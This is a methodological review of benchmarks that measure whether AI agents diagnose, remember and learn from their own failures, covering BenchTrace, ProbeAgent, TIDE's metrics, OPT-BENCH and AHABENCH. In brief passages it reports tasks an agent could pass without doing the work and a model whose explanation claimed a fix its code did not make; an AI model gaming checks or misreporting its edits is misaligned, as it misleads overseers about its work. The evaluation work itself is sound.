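The model being tested reads an episode and answers three questions. For detection, it judges whether the agent's performance could be improved. For localization, it identifies the steps that contain the most important failures. For diagnosis, it receives the correct steps, names the type of failure, and explains it in one sentence. An error in localization therefore can't lower the diagnosis score.

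To score localization, the researchers divide the number of steps in both the answer and the annotation by the number in either one. If the annotation marks the failure at steps 10 to 19 and the model answers 15 to 24, they share 5 steps out of 15, for a score of 0.33.

| Question | Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Correct answers | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Localization | Match, averaged over the model's answers | 0.460 | 0.569 |
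| Localization | Match, averaged over the annotated failures | 0.487 | 0.542 |
| Diagnosis | Correct failure type | 45.1% | 55.8% |
| Diagnosis | Word overlap with the annotated explanation | 0.339 | 0.330 |
| Diagnosis | Explanation as scored by a judge model | 0.597 | 0.754 |

Both models scored below 30% when an episode counted as correct only if the model got all three parts right. Both models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

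The detection scores are weak evidence that a model can recognize failure, because every annotated episode contains at least one failure and a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The published prompt for the text adventures also shows the agent's final score next to the maximum, which can give the failure away. A useful detection test also needs successful episodes, to measure how often the model reports a failure that isn't there.

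Qwen's explanations of the failures scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1's on word overlap, but the judge rated GPT-4.1's clearly higher. Two correct explanations can share few words, so the judge's score is probably the better measure.

To annotate the failures, people first reviewed a small batch of episodes to find common types of failure and wrote rules to detect them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then independently corrected the draft annotations that the rules produced, adding the location, type and cause of each failure. A human expert settled their disagreements about any failure that either model had marked as a main cause of the poor result. Before that, the two models often disagreed on the type of failure, with agreement ranging from 0.23 for grid navigation to 0.64 for web shopping, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some answers about failure type that were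 marked wrong may therefore be reasonable alternatives.

### Does a correct diagnosis change behavior?

*BenchTrace* separately tests whether agents act on what they have learned. The agent first studies an episode that contains a failure, sometimes followed by unrelated episodes. The test then places the agent in another episode, just before the same type of failure occurred, and checks whether it avoids the mistake.

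When the model had correctly detected, located and diagnosed an earlier mistake confined to a single step, agents avoided repeating it in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.3% of the other single-step cases. Even after a fully correct diagnosis, agents still repeated the mistake about half the time.

In 745 cases, the model found the step where the earlier failure occurred, and in 363 of those it also diagnosed the failure correctly. The published rates imply that the agents avoided the failure in only about 21% of the other 382 cases. Huang, Cheng and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation of the right step can mislead an agent. That is plausible, but failures may also be harder to avoid in the tasks where they are easier to locate.

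Agents that learned nothing from earlier episodes also avoided 15% to 58% of the failures, depending on the environment. An evaluator needs this baseline before crediting any avoided failure to a diagnosis.

A correct diagnosis can also be too narrow to help. After one episode of a detective game, a model wrote that the restaurant to the north was a deadly trap. This helps an agent on the same street, but not one in a different game. A more general reflection on the same part of the game was to examine any object that a character hands over.

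### ProbeAgent: testing a proposed cause on new tasks

A plausible explanation of a single failure is often easy to write but hard to check from that failure alone. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) tests explanations by using them to make predictions.

Suppose an agent analyzes a spreadsheet correctly but never saves the report it was asked for. One possible explanation is that it tends to stop once it has computed an answer, even when the task requires a file. To test this, *ProbeAgent* creates new tasks that keep the triggering condition (the agent must compute something and then deliver a file) but can change everything else. For example, a new task might be a database query with the output in a different format. If the same agent also stops without saving on the new task, the explanation gains support. If it tries to save the file and the write fails, that is a different error and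 doesn't support the explanation.

*ProbeAgent* requires at least three of these tasks to judge an explanation. It classifies the error as a behavior of the agent if the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, and as specific to the original task if it never recurs.

The study collected 1,244 explained failures from 22 configurations of models and harnesses, with starting tasks from 10 benchmarks. Only a small part of those failures went through the recurrence test. In that experiment, 119 of 239 proposed explanations were tested before the search budget ran out.

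| Result on the new tasks | Explanations | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| The error never recurred | 48 | 40.3% |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 | 21.8% |
| It recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three new tasks | 25 | 21.0% |

Among the 94 explanations with enough new tasks, about half predicted an error that never recurred, and only about a fifth met the standard for a recurring behavior. This is a good reason to distrust explanations based on one failure, but it doesn't show that half of them were wrong, because an agent may make a mistake only some of the time. A mistake that appears in 30% of suitable tasks has a 34% chance of not appearing in any of three such tasks.

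Recurrence doesn't prove the proposed cause either. *ProbeAgent* keeps the trigger in every new task, so it can't show that the error disappears when the trigger does. An agent that sometimes quits early, whatever the reason, would also fail to save some of its reports. Adding matched tasks without the trigger would help rule this out.

Some failures may also come from faulty tests. *ProbeAgent* first checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. The model that built the task then reviews it in a separate session. This review rejected 638 candidates that had passed the first check, most often because an agent could get credit without doing the work. Even so, a manual audit of 20 accepted environments found 6 with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

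In this method, GPT-5.6 Sol builds the new tasks, explains the failures and judges whether they recur, while the agent under test only attempts the tasks. The results therefore show the agent's failures but not whether it could have explained them itself. An evaluator could use the same method to test self-diagnosis by asking the agent to explain its failures and building the new tasks from its explanations.

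### Repairing old failures and solving new tasks

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) asked agents to explain their own failures. Each agent worked through tasks that its underlying model had already failed three times. After a failure, it reflected on it and updated its memory, a written set of skills, or the guidance in its harness. The agent never saw the verifier's verdict, and the researchers discarded any successes so that it could learn only from failures.

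The experiments covered ten models, three frameworks for storing lessons and four environments: ALFWorld (household chores), τ²-Bench-Verified (customer service), WebArena-Verified (websites) and WebShop (online shopping). After each update, the agent retried the tasks it had just learned from. At intervals, it also attempted a fixed set of new tasks without learning from them.

On WebArena-Verified, the agents recovered between 3.5% and 15.4% of the original tasks. On WebShop, which gives partial credit, their average scores on retries ranged from 2.5% to 11.8%. Results on new tasks mostly stayed flat or fell:

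| Environment | Model | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Verified, Reddit | Qwen3.5-4B | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| WebArena-Verified, Reddit | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| WebArena-Verified, Shopping Admin | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| WebShop | GLM-5.1 | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6% | 32.2% |

The Reddit set has only 27 new tasks, so the drop from 55.6% to 48.1% is a difference of two tasks. But the lack of improvement was common across models and environments, and it persisted when the researchers extended the ALFWorld series to 800 tasks.

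The repairs may be less impressive than the title suggests. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task. It will fail four times in a row about two-thirds of the time, so many such tasks would pass the screening, and the agent would then solve 10% of them on the next try without learning anything. Luck could therefore explain a good part of the 3.5% to 15.4% recovery rates.

Human reviewers examined the updates made by two of the models and found that Qwen3.5-27B had blamed the wrong cause in 31% to 53% of its updates, depending on the framework and environment. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range was 25% to 39%. In one case, an agent had to open a shop's "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" page but settled for "Racks, Shelves & Drawers", in a different department. It then saved a lesson that page labels and filters are good evidence of having reached the right page, even though it had accepted this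 page when the labels showed the wrong category name.

Correct diagnoses did not reliably improve results on new tasks. In five configurations, the researchers kept only the lessons that people had verified as correct. This modestly improved recovery of the original tasks in all five, but in four, final results on new tasks were no better than with no lessons. The lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task.

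Learning from successful runs improved results on new tasks more than learning from failures did, even when the agents saw the verifier's feedback on their failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a success shows a complete procedure that works, while a failure shows what to avoid. However, the successful runs came from tasks the model could already solve reliably, so the two groups' training tasks differed in difficulty as well as outcome.

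### A test that separates diagnosis from repair

These results suggest a procedure that an evaluator can add to most closed-loop tests. It works best with planted faults, because the evaluator then knows the true cause. The tank controller from the firmware benchmark can illustrate the procedure. Its pump must turn on when the level is below 30, turn off when it is above 80, and stay as it was in between.

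1. Plant the fault. The evaluator starts with a correct controller and changes it so that the pump always turns off between 30 and 80. The original must pass the hidden tests and the changed version must fail them.
2. Record the diagnosis before the retry. The agent receives the brief, the code and a message that the controller failed. Before it can edit anything, it has to state what goes wrong, where and why, and name a test that would give a different result if its explanation were wrong. It can't revise this answer later.
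3. Score the diagnosis. "The code forgets the pump's previous state between 30 and 80" is correct. "The pump turns off too early" describes the symptom and earns partial credit. "The sensor readings are noisy" is wrong.
4. Let the agent repair the controller. The evaluator runs the hidden tests and also checks whether the planted fault is gone, since a passing repair may leave it in place.
5. Change the task. The new program controls a fan that must turn on above 40 °C, turn off below 25 °C, and stay as it was in between. It contains the same kind of fault, but the names, numbers and direction are different.
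6. Keep the symptom and change the cause. In another version, the fan remembers its state correctly but shuts off between readings because a timeout is 100 milliseconds instead of 1,000. An agent that simply repeats its last repair will fail here.

Clark and colleagues' checklist is a good template for step 3. It covers whether the diagnosis names the component where the fault began, gives the specific details, and gets the extent of the damage right. On 100 diagnoses, a judge model using this checklist agreed with a human expert 95% of the time.

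The combination of results is more informative than any one score:

| Diagnosis | Same task | Changed tasks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | Pass | The agent found the cause and can use what it knows elsewhere |
| Correct | Pass | Fail | It understood this case but didn't generalize |
| Correct | Fail | Fail | It can't carry out the repair |
| Wrong | Pass | Fail | It guessed, or rewrote the code and removed the fault by accident |
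| Wrong | Pass | Pass | It has a reliable way of rewriting such code, or the scoring of its diagnosis was too strict |

Any single row could still be luck, so the evaluator should repeat the test with many different faults and add three comparison groups. The first makes independent retries, as a baseline. The second receives the correct diagnosis, which measures only the agent's ability to repair. The third gets the ordinary failure message but doesn't have to write a diagnosis, because writing one may improve the retry. If the third group passes less often than the group that writes a diagnosis, then writing it has improved the retry, and the test's pass rate will overstate how well the agent does in ordinary use.

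## Testing whether records of past attempts help

An agent that keeps no record of its failures may repeat them, but an agent that rereads every failed attempt may keep returning to the same bad idea. Agents use four main kinds of record:

- A full transcript contains every earlier attempt and the feedback on it, word for word.
- A summary is a shorter account of those attempts, usually written by a language model.
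- A structured log has an entry for each failure, with fixed fields such as what the agent tried and what went wrong.
- A lesson is a general rule or procedure that the agent saves from one task for use on others.

Transcripts, summaries and logs mostly serve retries of the same task, while a lesson has to work on a task the agent hasn't seen.

### A sample log entry

Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tested structured logs on scientific programming. In one task, the agent had to map one person's EEG signals (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) onto another's. It tried to train a neural network called a U-Net and ran out of time. Its second attempt cut the training from about 7,800 steps to 260, and its third used a smaller network, but both also timed out. In Wang's format, a log entry for these failures would look roughly like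 this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was tried | Three versions of a U-Net, with less training and then a smaller network |
| What was observed | All three timed out |
| Suspected cause | Training this kind of network takes too long on an ordinary processor |
| Type of failure | The method, not a bug in the code |
| What to try next | Fit a linear regression to each of the 17 channels, which has an exact solution |

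A new agent that saw only the log entry used linear regression and passed.

In this system, a second agent called the curator writes the entry from the failed attempt's code and output. It must choose the type of failure from a fixed list and recommend retrying, changing the method, narrowing the claim or abandoning the approach. Using a separate curator avoids relying on the failed agent's account of its own work. But the curator also adds a new diagnosis and advice to the record of the attempt, so either the record or these additions could explain a later success.

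### The negative-knowledge experiment

Wang tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 under five conditions on 38 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of data analysis tasks from published research. The prompts differed only in what they included about earlier failures.

| Condition | What the agent sees of earlier failures | Tasks passed | Length of the record, in tokens | Median tokens per task, all steps |
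|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Nothing | 12 (31.6%) | None | Not reported |
| Fresh retry | Nothing | 12 (31.6%) | None | Not reported |
| Retry with a log entry | One entry about the first failure | 14 (36.8%) | 296 | 53,000 |
| Self-debugging, up to three rounds | Earlier code and error output | 17 (44.7%) | 1,109 | 56,000 |
| Retry with a distilled entry | One entry about three failed rounds | 18 (47.4%) | 795 | 101,000 |

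The best test of whether the record helps is to compare a fresh retry with a retry that includes one log entry, because both get the same number of attempts. The retry with the entry solved two more tasks. Even if the results differed on only those two tasks, chance alone would make both differences favor the same condition half the time.

The scoring may also favor the log-entry condition. An entry exists only if the first attempt failed, so this condition's score presumably also counts tasks that the first attempt passed. Wang describes the fresh retry as a resample of the first attempt, which suggests that its 12 passes came from the second attempt alone. A fair baseline would count every task that either attempt solved, which could be more than 12.

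The comparison between the distilled entry and self-debugging doesn't isolate the effect of the record. The entry comes after three failed rounds, so the agent that reads it is making a fourth attempt, while self-debugging stops at three. The results differ by a single task, and a fourth round of self-debugging would show whether the entry or the extra attempt accounts for it.

Wang also reports that the entries use 28% to 73% fewer tokens than self-debugging, but this counts only the length of the record. The curator used about 19,000 tokens to write an entry about one failure and 27,000 to write an entry about three failures. With every step included, the distilled entry used about 80% more tokens than self-debugging. Writing an entry could still be worthwhile if many later agents read it.

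### Full transcripts and summaries

Yen and colleagues normally showed the model all its earlier attempts and the feedback on each one. They also ran tests that replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, and matched 2,520 pairs of trajectories with the same task, model, feedback, grader and number of attempts.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Change in success with a summary, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 360 | −14.4 |
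| ResearchRubrics (research reports) | 180 | −7.2 |
| CLBench DKR (specialist knowledge) | 180 | −6.1 |
| AdvancedIF (complicated instructions) | 200 | −0.5 |
| HumanEval Pro (coding) | 800 | +0.5 |
| MBPP Pro (coding) | 800 | +1.8 |

This isolates the effect of the record much better than comparing self-debugging with a distilled entry does, because only the history changed. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that a medical answer or a report has to keep many details that were already right, and a summary can drop them, whereas in coding the latest test results may contain most of what the model needs. But this doesn't easily explain why summaries made almost no difference on AdvancedIF, which also has many requirements per task.

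The number of pairs makes the results look more precise than they are. The 180 pairs for CLBench DKR come from only two models and 30 tasks, and the study gives no confidence intervals. The HealthBench drop is the most convincing result, although it also comes from two models.

A full transcript can also do harm. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly refined its answers with earlier drafts in view. When the same model instead produced independent answers and the most common one was chosen, accuracy rose steadily with the number of answers. The paper suggests that errors in earlier drafts bias the next one. In *SimulCost*, records of past simulation settings similarly seemed to anchor the agent's search. However, the comparison with majority voting in *Contextual Drag* doesn't isolate the transcript's effect, because voting also combines many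 answers. A better control would be to have the model produce one new answer with the old drafts removed.

### TIDE's Memory Index

*TIDE* (2026) measures how much an agent's history helps it within a single attempt, which consists of many actions. It compares runs in which the agent sees all its earlier actions and their results with runs in which the agent sees only the task and the current situation.

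Memory Index = score with history − score without history

The score is the share of tasks solved so far, averaged over a fixed number of turns, so an agent that solves tasks sooner scores higher. The table gives the score with history, out of 100, and the Memory Index in brackets.

| Model | BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | AlfWorld (household chores) |
|---|---|---|---|
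| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.2 (+0.3) | 75.0 (+1.7) | 62.9 (+62.2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 (+7.7) | 72.6 (−2.2) | 64.1 (+63.3) |
| GLM-4-32B | 57.5 (+30.5) | 49.9 (+5.5) | 29.0 (+29.0) |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 51.3 (−11.7) | 48.8 (−21.9) | 9.8 (+9.8) |

A value near zero means that history made little difference, not that the agent handles its memory badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro can see all the blocks in BlocksWorld and plan from there, so it has little use for a list of past moves.

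A negative value means the agent did better without its history. Phi-4-reasoning scored 48.8 on FrozenLake with history and 70.7 without it. *TIDE* suggests that irrelevant details distract some models when the current situation already contains everything they need. It calls negative values common, but most are small. On FrozenLake, 7 of the 17 models had negative values, 5 of them between −0.5 and −2.2. With 100 tasks, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

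A high value can also be misread. In AlfWorld, the agent can't see the whole house, so without history it doesn't know where it has already looked. Almost every model scored close to zero without history, so its Memory Index nearly equaled its score with history. The near-zero scores show that the task requires memory, but a high index there doesn't mean that an agent uses its memory well.

*TIDE* also varied the amount of history. Most of the benefit came from the five most recent turns. When four small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, summarized their own progress in five environments, their scores fell in 19 of the 20 cases. Stronger models might write better summaries.

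### Twenty steps with and without history

In *OPT-BENCH*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do better when they can see their earlier attempts. They gave 19 models 20 machine-learning tasks from the competition site Kaggle and 10 NP-hard problems (problems that no known method solves quickly in every large case), such as finding a short route through many cities. In one condition, the model could see its earlier solutions and their results. In the other, it made the same number of attempts but saw no history.

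The table shows how many tasks each model did better on with history, followed by how many it did better on without.

| Model | Machine learning, 5 steps | Machine learning, 20 steps | NP-hard, 5 steps | NP-hard, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13–7 | 18–2 | 5–5 | 4–6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14–6 | 14–6 | 8–2 | 7–3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | 12–8 | 11–9 | 6–4 | 5–5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8–12 | 6–14 | 6–4 | 8–2 |

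GPT-4o's 18 wins out of 20 are hard to explain by chance, but 14 out of 20 is weak evidence for any one model. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that history helps strong models on machine-learning tasks, where a change in accuracy indicates which direction to try next. They conclude that it helps much less on NP-hard problems, where the feedback may be only that a route is invalid. On one such problem, models often discarded a nearly valid route and built a new one instead of repairing a single broken link.

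The effect of history differs less between the two kinds of problem when all 19 models are included. After 20 steps, runs with history won 62% of the machine-learning comparisons and 57% of the NP-hard ones. Small models account for much of the reduced difference. With history, Qwen2.5-3B did worse on machine-learning problems but better on NP-hard ones, where 38% of its solutions were invalid, compared with 58% without history.

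More attempts also helped when the model had no history of earlier ones. On the NP-hard problems, GPT-4o without history closed 40% of the gap between the starting solution and an expert method after 5 steps, and 54% after 20. With history, it closed 41% after 5 steps and 47% after 20.

This experiment compares a complete feedback loop with independent retries. Removing the history also removes the feedback on earlier attempts, so the results can't show whether a transcript, a summary or a log would work best. The models are fairly old, and Li, Chen and colleagues say they couldn't afford to test newer ones such as GPT-5.2.

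### Lessons for new problems

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, even lessons that people had verified usually did not improve performance on new tasks.

Wang reports a better result in mathematical physics. Agents first ran tests on a recently introduced pair of wave equations and some simpler related equations, and saved 58 records, 43 of them about failures. New agents then tried to solve three further problems involving the pair. They solved none without the records, one with only the records of successes, and all three with the records of failures.

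At least one of these successes tested transfer only weakly. In the third problem, a wave meets a steep moving front, and the simulation becomes unstable without enough artificial viscosity (a term that smooths sharp changes). The agent's notes show that a failure record included a viscosity that had already worked for exactly the same starting front, so the agent could look up the answer. The record was "negative" because it described a failed approach, but it also contained a successful one.

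A second experiment used equations in which the wave follows a different law. Agents without records solved none of four tasks, and agents with the old records solved two. This is a better test of transfer, though four tasks are far too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) holds the later task fixed and varies the agent's earlier experience. In one part, the agent asks up to 20 questions to work out the hidden explanation of a strange story, either with no preparation or after working through six other stories. The records of those six stories include the official solution, a model dialogue, and the agent's own guess and score.

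| Model | Score without earlier stories | Score with them | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.5 | 37.1 | +12.6 (7.4 to 20.0) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 9.4 | 15.3 | +5.9 (−1.3 to 14.3) |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.2 | 36.3 | +4.1 (−0.8 to 9.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.6 | 44.4 | +2.8 (−2.6 to 9.8) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.4 | 18.5 | −3.8 (−22.5 to 4.3) |

Only Qwen clearly improved. Because the benchmark has only seven stories, it can reliably detect only gains of at least about 10 to 15 points for most of these models, so smaller benefits may have gone unnoticed. Hints about the current story helped the agents much more than solved examples of other problems did, raising average scores by 39 to 57 points.

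The second part of the benchmark varied the content of the record. The agent first attempted a computation, then received either the correct answer alone or a full lesson, which added an explanation and working code. It then repeated the computation on new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new tasks after the full lesson and 6% after the answer alone. All seven models scored 32 to 90 percentage points higher with the full lesson. A record of how to get a result is evidently far more useful than a record of the result alone, although running supplied code is a much easier test than working out a method. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the code.

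In the third part, agents ran a simulated vending business for a year and saw the current state of the business and at most eight summaries of recent events. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro repeatedly tried to buy or stock products that didn't fit the machine's small slots. It eventually found a workable approach in three of five runs and went bankrupt in the other two. Every agent had the same limit on its history, so we can't tell whether a permanent note about slot sizes would have prevented the mistake.

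### Changing only the record

In Wang's physics experiments, agents had to list the records they relied on and those they rejected, and give a reason. This makes their choices easier to inspect, although an agent can cite a record and then do what it would have done anyway. Keeping or citing a log shows that the agent follows the instruction to do so, but the evaluator has to remove or alter the log to find out whether the agent uses it.

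Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether past records help in four systems that save experience for later tasks. They removed the records, shuffled the steps, replaced the contents with material from unrelated tasks, or filled the space with meaningless symbols. On most tasks, agents did much worse when they lost the full trajectories of earlier successes or received irrelevant ones. Changes to condensed lessons usually made little difference.

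Removing records is not enough to test whether their contents help. In one system that stored only condensed lessons, removing them lowered success on all four sets of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant lessons or meaningless symbols had almost no effect and sometimes slightly improved the results. An evaluator who had only removed the lessons would have concluded that their contents were useful. The agents seem to have benefited from something else about the prompt, perhaps just the presence of a block of text.

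A good test keeps the agent, the attempts and the feedback the same, and changes only the record of those attempts. The evaluator can save a set of failed attempts and start every condition from that set, with the latest feedback shown each time.

| Record | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| None, only the latest feedback | How well the agent does without a history |
| Full transcript | Whether the history adds anything to the latest feedback |
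| Summary | What the agent loses or gains when the history is condensed |
| Structured log | Whether a fixed format works better than a summary |
| Log from an unrelated task, of equal length | Whether any text in this format would help |
| Log with one important detail changed | Whether the agent acts on what the log contains |

Each condition should get the same number of further attempts, and the token count should include the tokens used to write the record. If a separate model writes the record, the evaluator should also test a version without that model's advice on what to try next. Otherwise, the evaluator could mistake a benefit from the advice for a benefit from remembering the failures.

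An agent that ignores bad advice in the altered log may be showing good judgment. In the EEG task, for example, it might reject a suggestion to train an even larger network because it can see that the smaller ones timed out. A better alteration would be a false entry saying that linear regression had already been tried and had scored too low, which the agent couldn't easily dismiss without running the regression. If agents with the accurate log usually choose regression and agents with the false entry usually avoid it, the log is affecting their decisions.

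## Measuring whether the agent changes its strategy

After a failure, an agent can submit the same thing again, adjust some details, or try a different approach. Each of these counts as a new attempt, so an evaluator has to compare the attempts, not just count them, to tell whether the strategy changed.

### Repeats, adjustments and new approaches

The table applies this distinction to Wang's EEG task, in which the agent's neural network kept running out of time.

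| What changed | Example from the EEG task | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Submitting the same training script again | The attempt matches an earlier one exactly |
| Details | Less training, or a smaller network | The text differs, but the method is the same |
| Approach | Linear regression instead of a neural network | The method falls in a different category on a list drawn up beforehand |

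A script can find exact repeats, but it should compare each attempt with all the earlier ones. Yen and colleagues describe a coding run in which Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted the same program three times, changed it on the fourth attempt, and returned to the original on the fifth. Comparing each of the four revisions only with the attempt just before it finds two repeats and misses the third, the return to the original program.

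The explanations in that run were also misleading. The run used the faulty task with the undisclosed function name `any_account_below_zero`. On the fourth attempt, the model pointed out the naming mismatch in its explanation but kept the old name in the code. An evaluator should therefore check the submission for the change rather than rely on the agent's explanation.

Attempts that differ in their text can also be the same in practice. In *SimulCost*, the agent tried three grid spacings that all rounded to the same grid. Comparing the results as well as the settings would have revealed the repetition.

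Telling a new approach from a change of detail takes more judgment. The evaluator should list the possible approaches before reading the trajectories, because otherwise almost any edit could be counted as a new approach. For software tasks, useful evidence includes which files and functions each patch edits and how much of the previous patch it keeps.

Whether an agent should change its approach depends on why its attempt failed. The agent that left a slash out of a file path needed to correct one line, and rewriting the whole program could have introduced new bugs. But an agent whose method is too slow will gain little from tidying its code.

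An agent that makes more tool calls has not necessarily changed its strategy. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models tools that sometimes returned plausible but wrong answers. The agents often made more tool calls when the answers were wrong, and some questioned an answer in their reasoning or stated the correct one. On average, they still adopted more than a third of the wrong answers from each kind of tool, and 68.0% of those from web search.

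### TIDE's Area Under Variation

*TIDE*, whose Memory Index measures the value of an agent's history, also has a measure of how soon agents succeed and a measure of how often they go round in circles. The first is the Area Under Variation, or AUV. Let P_t be the share of tasks that the agent has solved within t turns, and let T be the number of turns in the test. Then

AUV = (1/T) × the sum of (P_t + P_{t+1}) / 2, from t = 0 to t = T − 1

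With 20 turns, a task solved on turn 5 adds 0.775 to the total before averaging over tasks, a task solved on turn 15 adds 0.275, and an unsolved task adds nothing. The formula can be rearranged to show that AUV depends on only two results:

AUV = success rate × (T + 0.5 − average turn of success) / T

In AlfWorld, the household-chores environment, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7% of tasks, but DeepSeek's AUV was 59.0 out of 100 and Gemini's was 62.9. If all their successes came within the 60-turn window, DeepSeek took about 17 turns on average to solve a task and Gemini took about 14.

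Two agents with very different success rates can also get the same AUV. In AlfWorld, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4-32B both scored 29.0, although gpt-oss-120b solved 50.7% of the tasks and GLM-4-32B only 37.9%. GLM-4-32B made up the difference by succeeding much sooner, on about turn 15 instead of turn 26. An evaluator should therefore report the success rate next to the AUV, although neither number shows whether a slow agent was exploring or stuck.

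### TIDE's Loop Ratio

The Loop Ratio measures one way an agent can get stuck, which is by repeating the same actions. *TIDE* calls a series of actions a cycle if it returns the environment to the state it started from without passing through any other state twice. A single action that changes nothing also counts as a cycle. If the agent immediately repeats the same cycle, the repeat is a loop.

Loop Ratio = actions spent in loops / all actions

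Suppose an agent is looking for a pen, and starts in front of a closed drawer:

| Action | State afterwards | Part of a loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | Drawer open | No |
| Close the drawer | Drawer closed | No |
| Open the drawer | Drawer open | Yes |
| Close the drawer | Drawer closed | Yes |
| Go to the desk | At the desk | No |
| Take the pen | Holding the pen | No |

The Loop Ratio is 2/6, or 33%. The first two actions form a cycle, but they don't count as a loop because the agent may have learned what was in the drawer. The next two repeat that cycle exactly, so they count. The overlapping cycle from "drawer open" back to "drawer open" doesn't count because the agent doesn't repeat it.

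This result follows from the paper's definition, but its pseudocode, read literally, gives zero. The pseudocode stores only where the most recent cycle ended. In this example, the overlapping cycle ends between the two open-and-close cycles, so those two are no longer counted as consecutive. The same thing happens with every repeated cycle of two or more actions, so the pseudocode would detect only a single action that the agent repeats without any effect, such as walking into a wall. If the code behind the published results works the same way, those results understate looping. Anyone implementing the measure should test it on this six-action example first.

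The table shows some of the published results for FrozenLake, the grid-crossing game, and WebShop, the online-shopping environment.

| Model | FrozenLake, Loop Ratio | FrozenLake, success | WebShop, Loop Ratio | WebShop, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.3% | 6.0% | 17.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 61.0% | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 15.0% |
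| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4% | 12.0% | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 43.2% |

An agent can avoid loops without solving the task, by making a new mistake each time. On FrozenLake, Llama-3.1-8B rarely looped but solved only 12% of the tasks, while the larger Qwen model looped far more and solved 61%. *TIDE* reports that larger models in the same family consistently loop less, but the larger Qwen model looped slightly more than the smaller one here.

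*TIDE* also describes loops as widespread, which seems too strong. The Loop Ratio was above 10% in only 18 of the 85 combinations of model and environment, and the DeepSeek and Gemini models almost never looped. For models at least as good as these, a ratio near zero is expected, so an evaluator learns little from it.

Loops were more of a problem in OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer. There, *TIDE* treated two screenshots as the same state if they were almost identical. One agent, UI-TARS-72B-DPO, had an AUV of 26.3 in runs without loops and 5.3 in runs with them. Task difficulty probably explains some of this difference, since a hard task can cause both loops and failure.

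The measure counts only exact repeats, so it also misses an agent that keeps making tiny, useless adjustments. Someone has to read the revisions to catch these adjustments.

### What revisions do with feedback

Yen and colleagues first counted how often models resubmitted the same program in coding tasks. In 48% of its revisions, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted the exact program that had just failed, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted a program unchanged.

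Claude Opus 5.5 then examined revisions on about 100 tasks in coding, instruction following and specialist knowledge. It listed each change requested in the feedback and judged whether the next attempt made it, without seeing which model had written the attempt or whether it had passed. Of 842 revisions, 22% made none of the requested changes, 34% made some at least partly, and 44% made them all.

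A second model, Claude Sonnet, chose the same category for 80% of a sample. Agreement was lowest on the specialist-knowledge tasks, where it's harder to decide whether an answer has dealt with a comment. No person labeled these revisions, so the percentages are only as reliable as the two Claude models.

Some of the unhelpful revisions were substantial rewrites. In one task, the model had to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline questions about anything else. A user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered the question and received feedback that it should have declined. It kept answering and changed only the job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. All five attempts failed for the same reason. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt, and passed on its fourth.

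An agent can also satisfy every request and still fail because it breaks something that was right before. In a review of a podcast's ethics with 18 requirements, GPT-5.2 failed these on successive attempts:

| Attempt | Requirements failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 8, 11 and 16 |
| 2 | 8, 11 and 16 |
| 3 | 4 and 16 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 |

The number of failures fell from four to one, but some requirements failed after passing on earlier attempts. Requirement 4 passed on the second attempt and failed again on the third. On the fifth attempt, the model fixed requirement 4 and broke requirement 11, which had passed twice. The grader was also more lenient about requirement 16 in the later attempts, so part of the progress may not be real.

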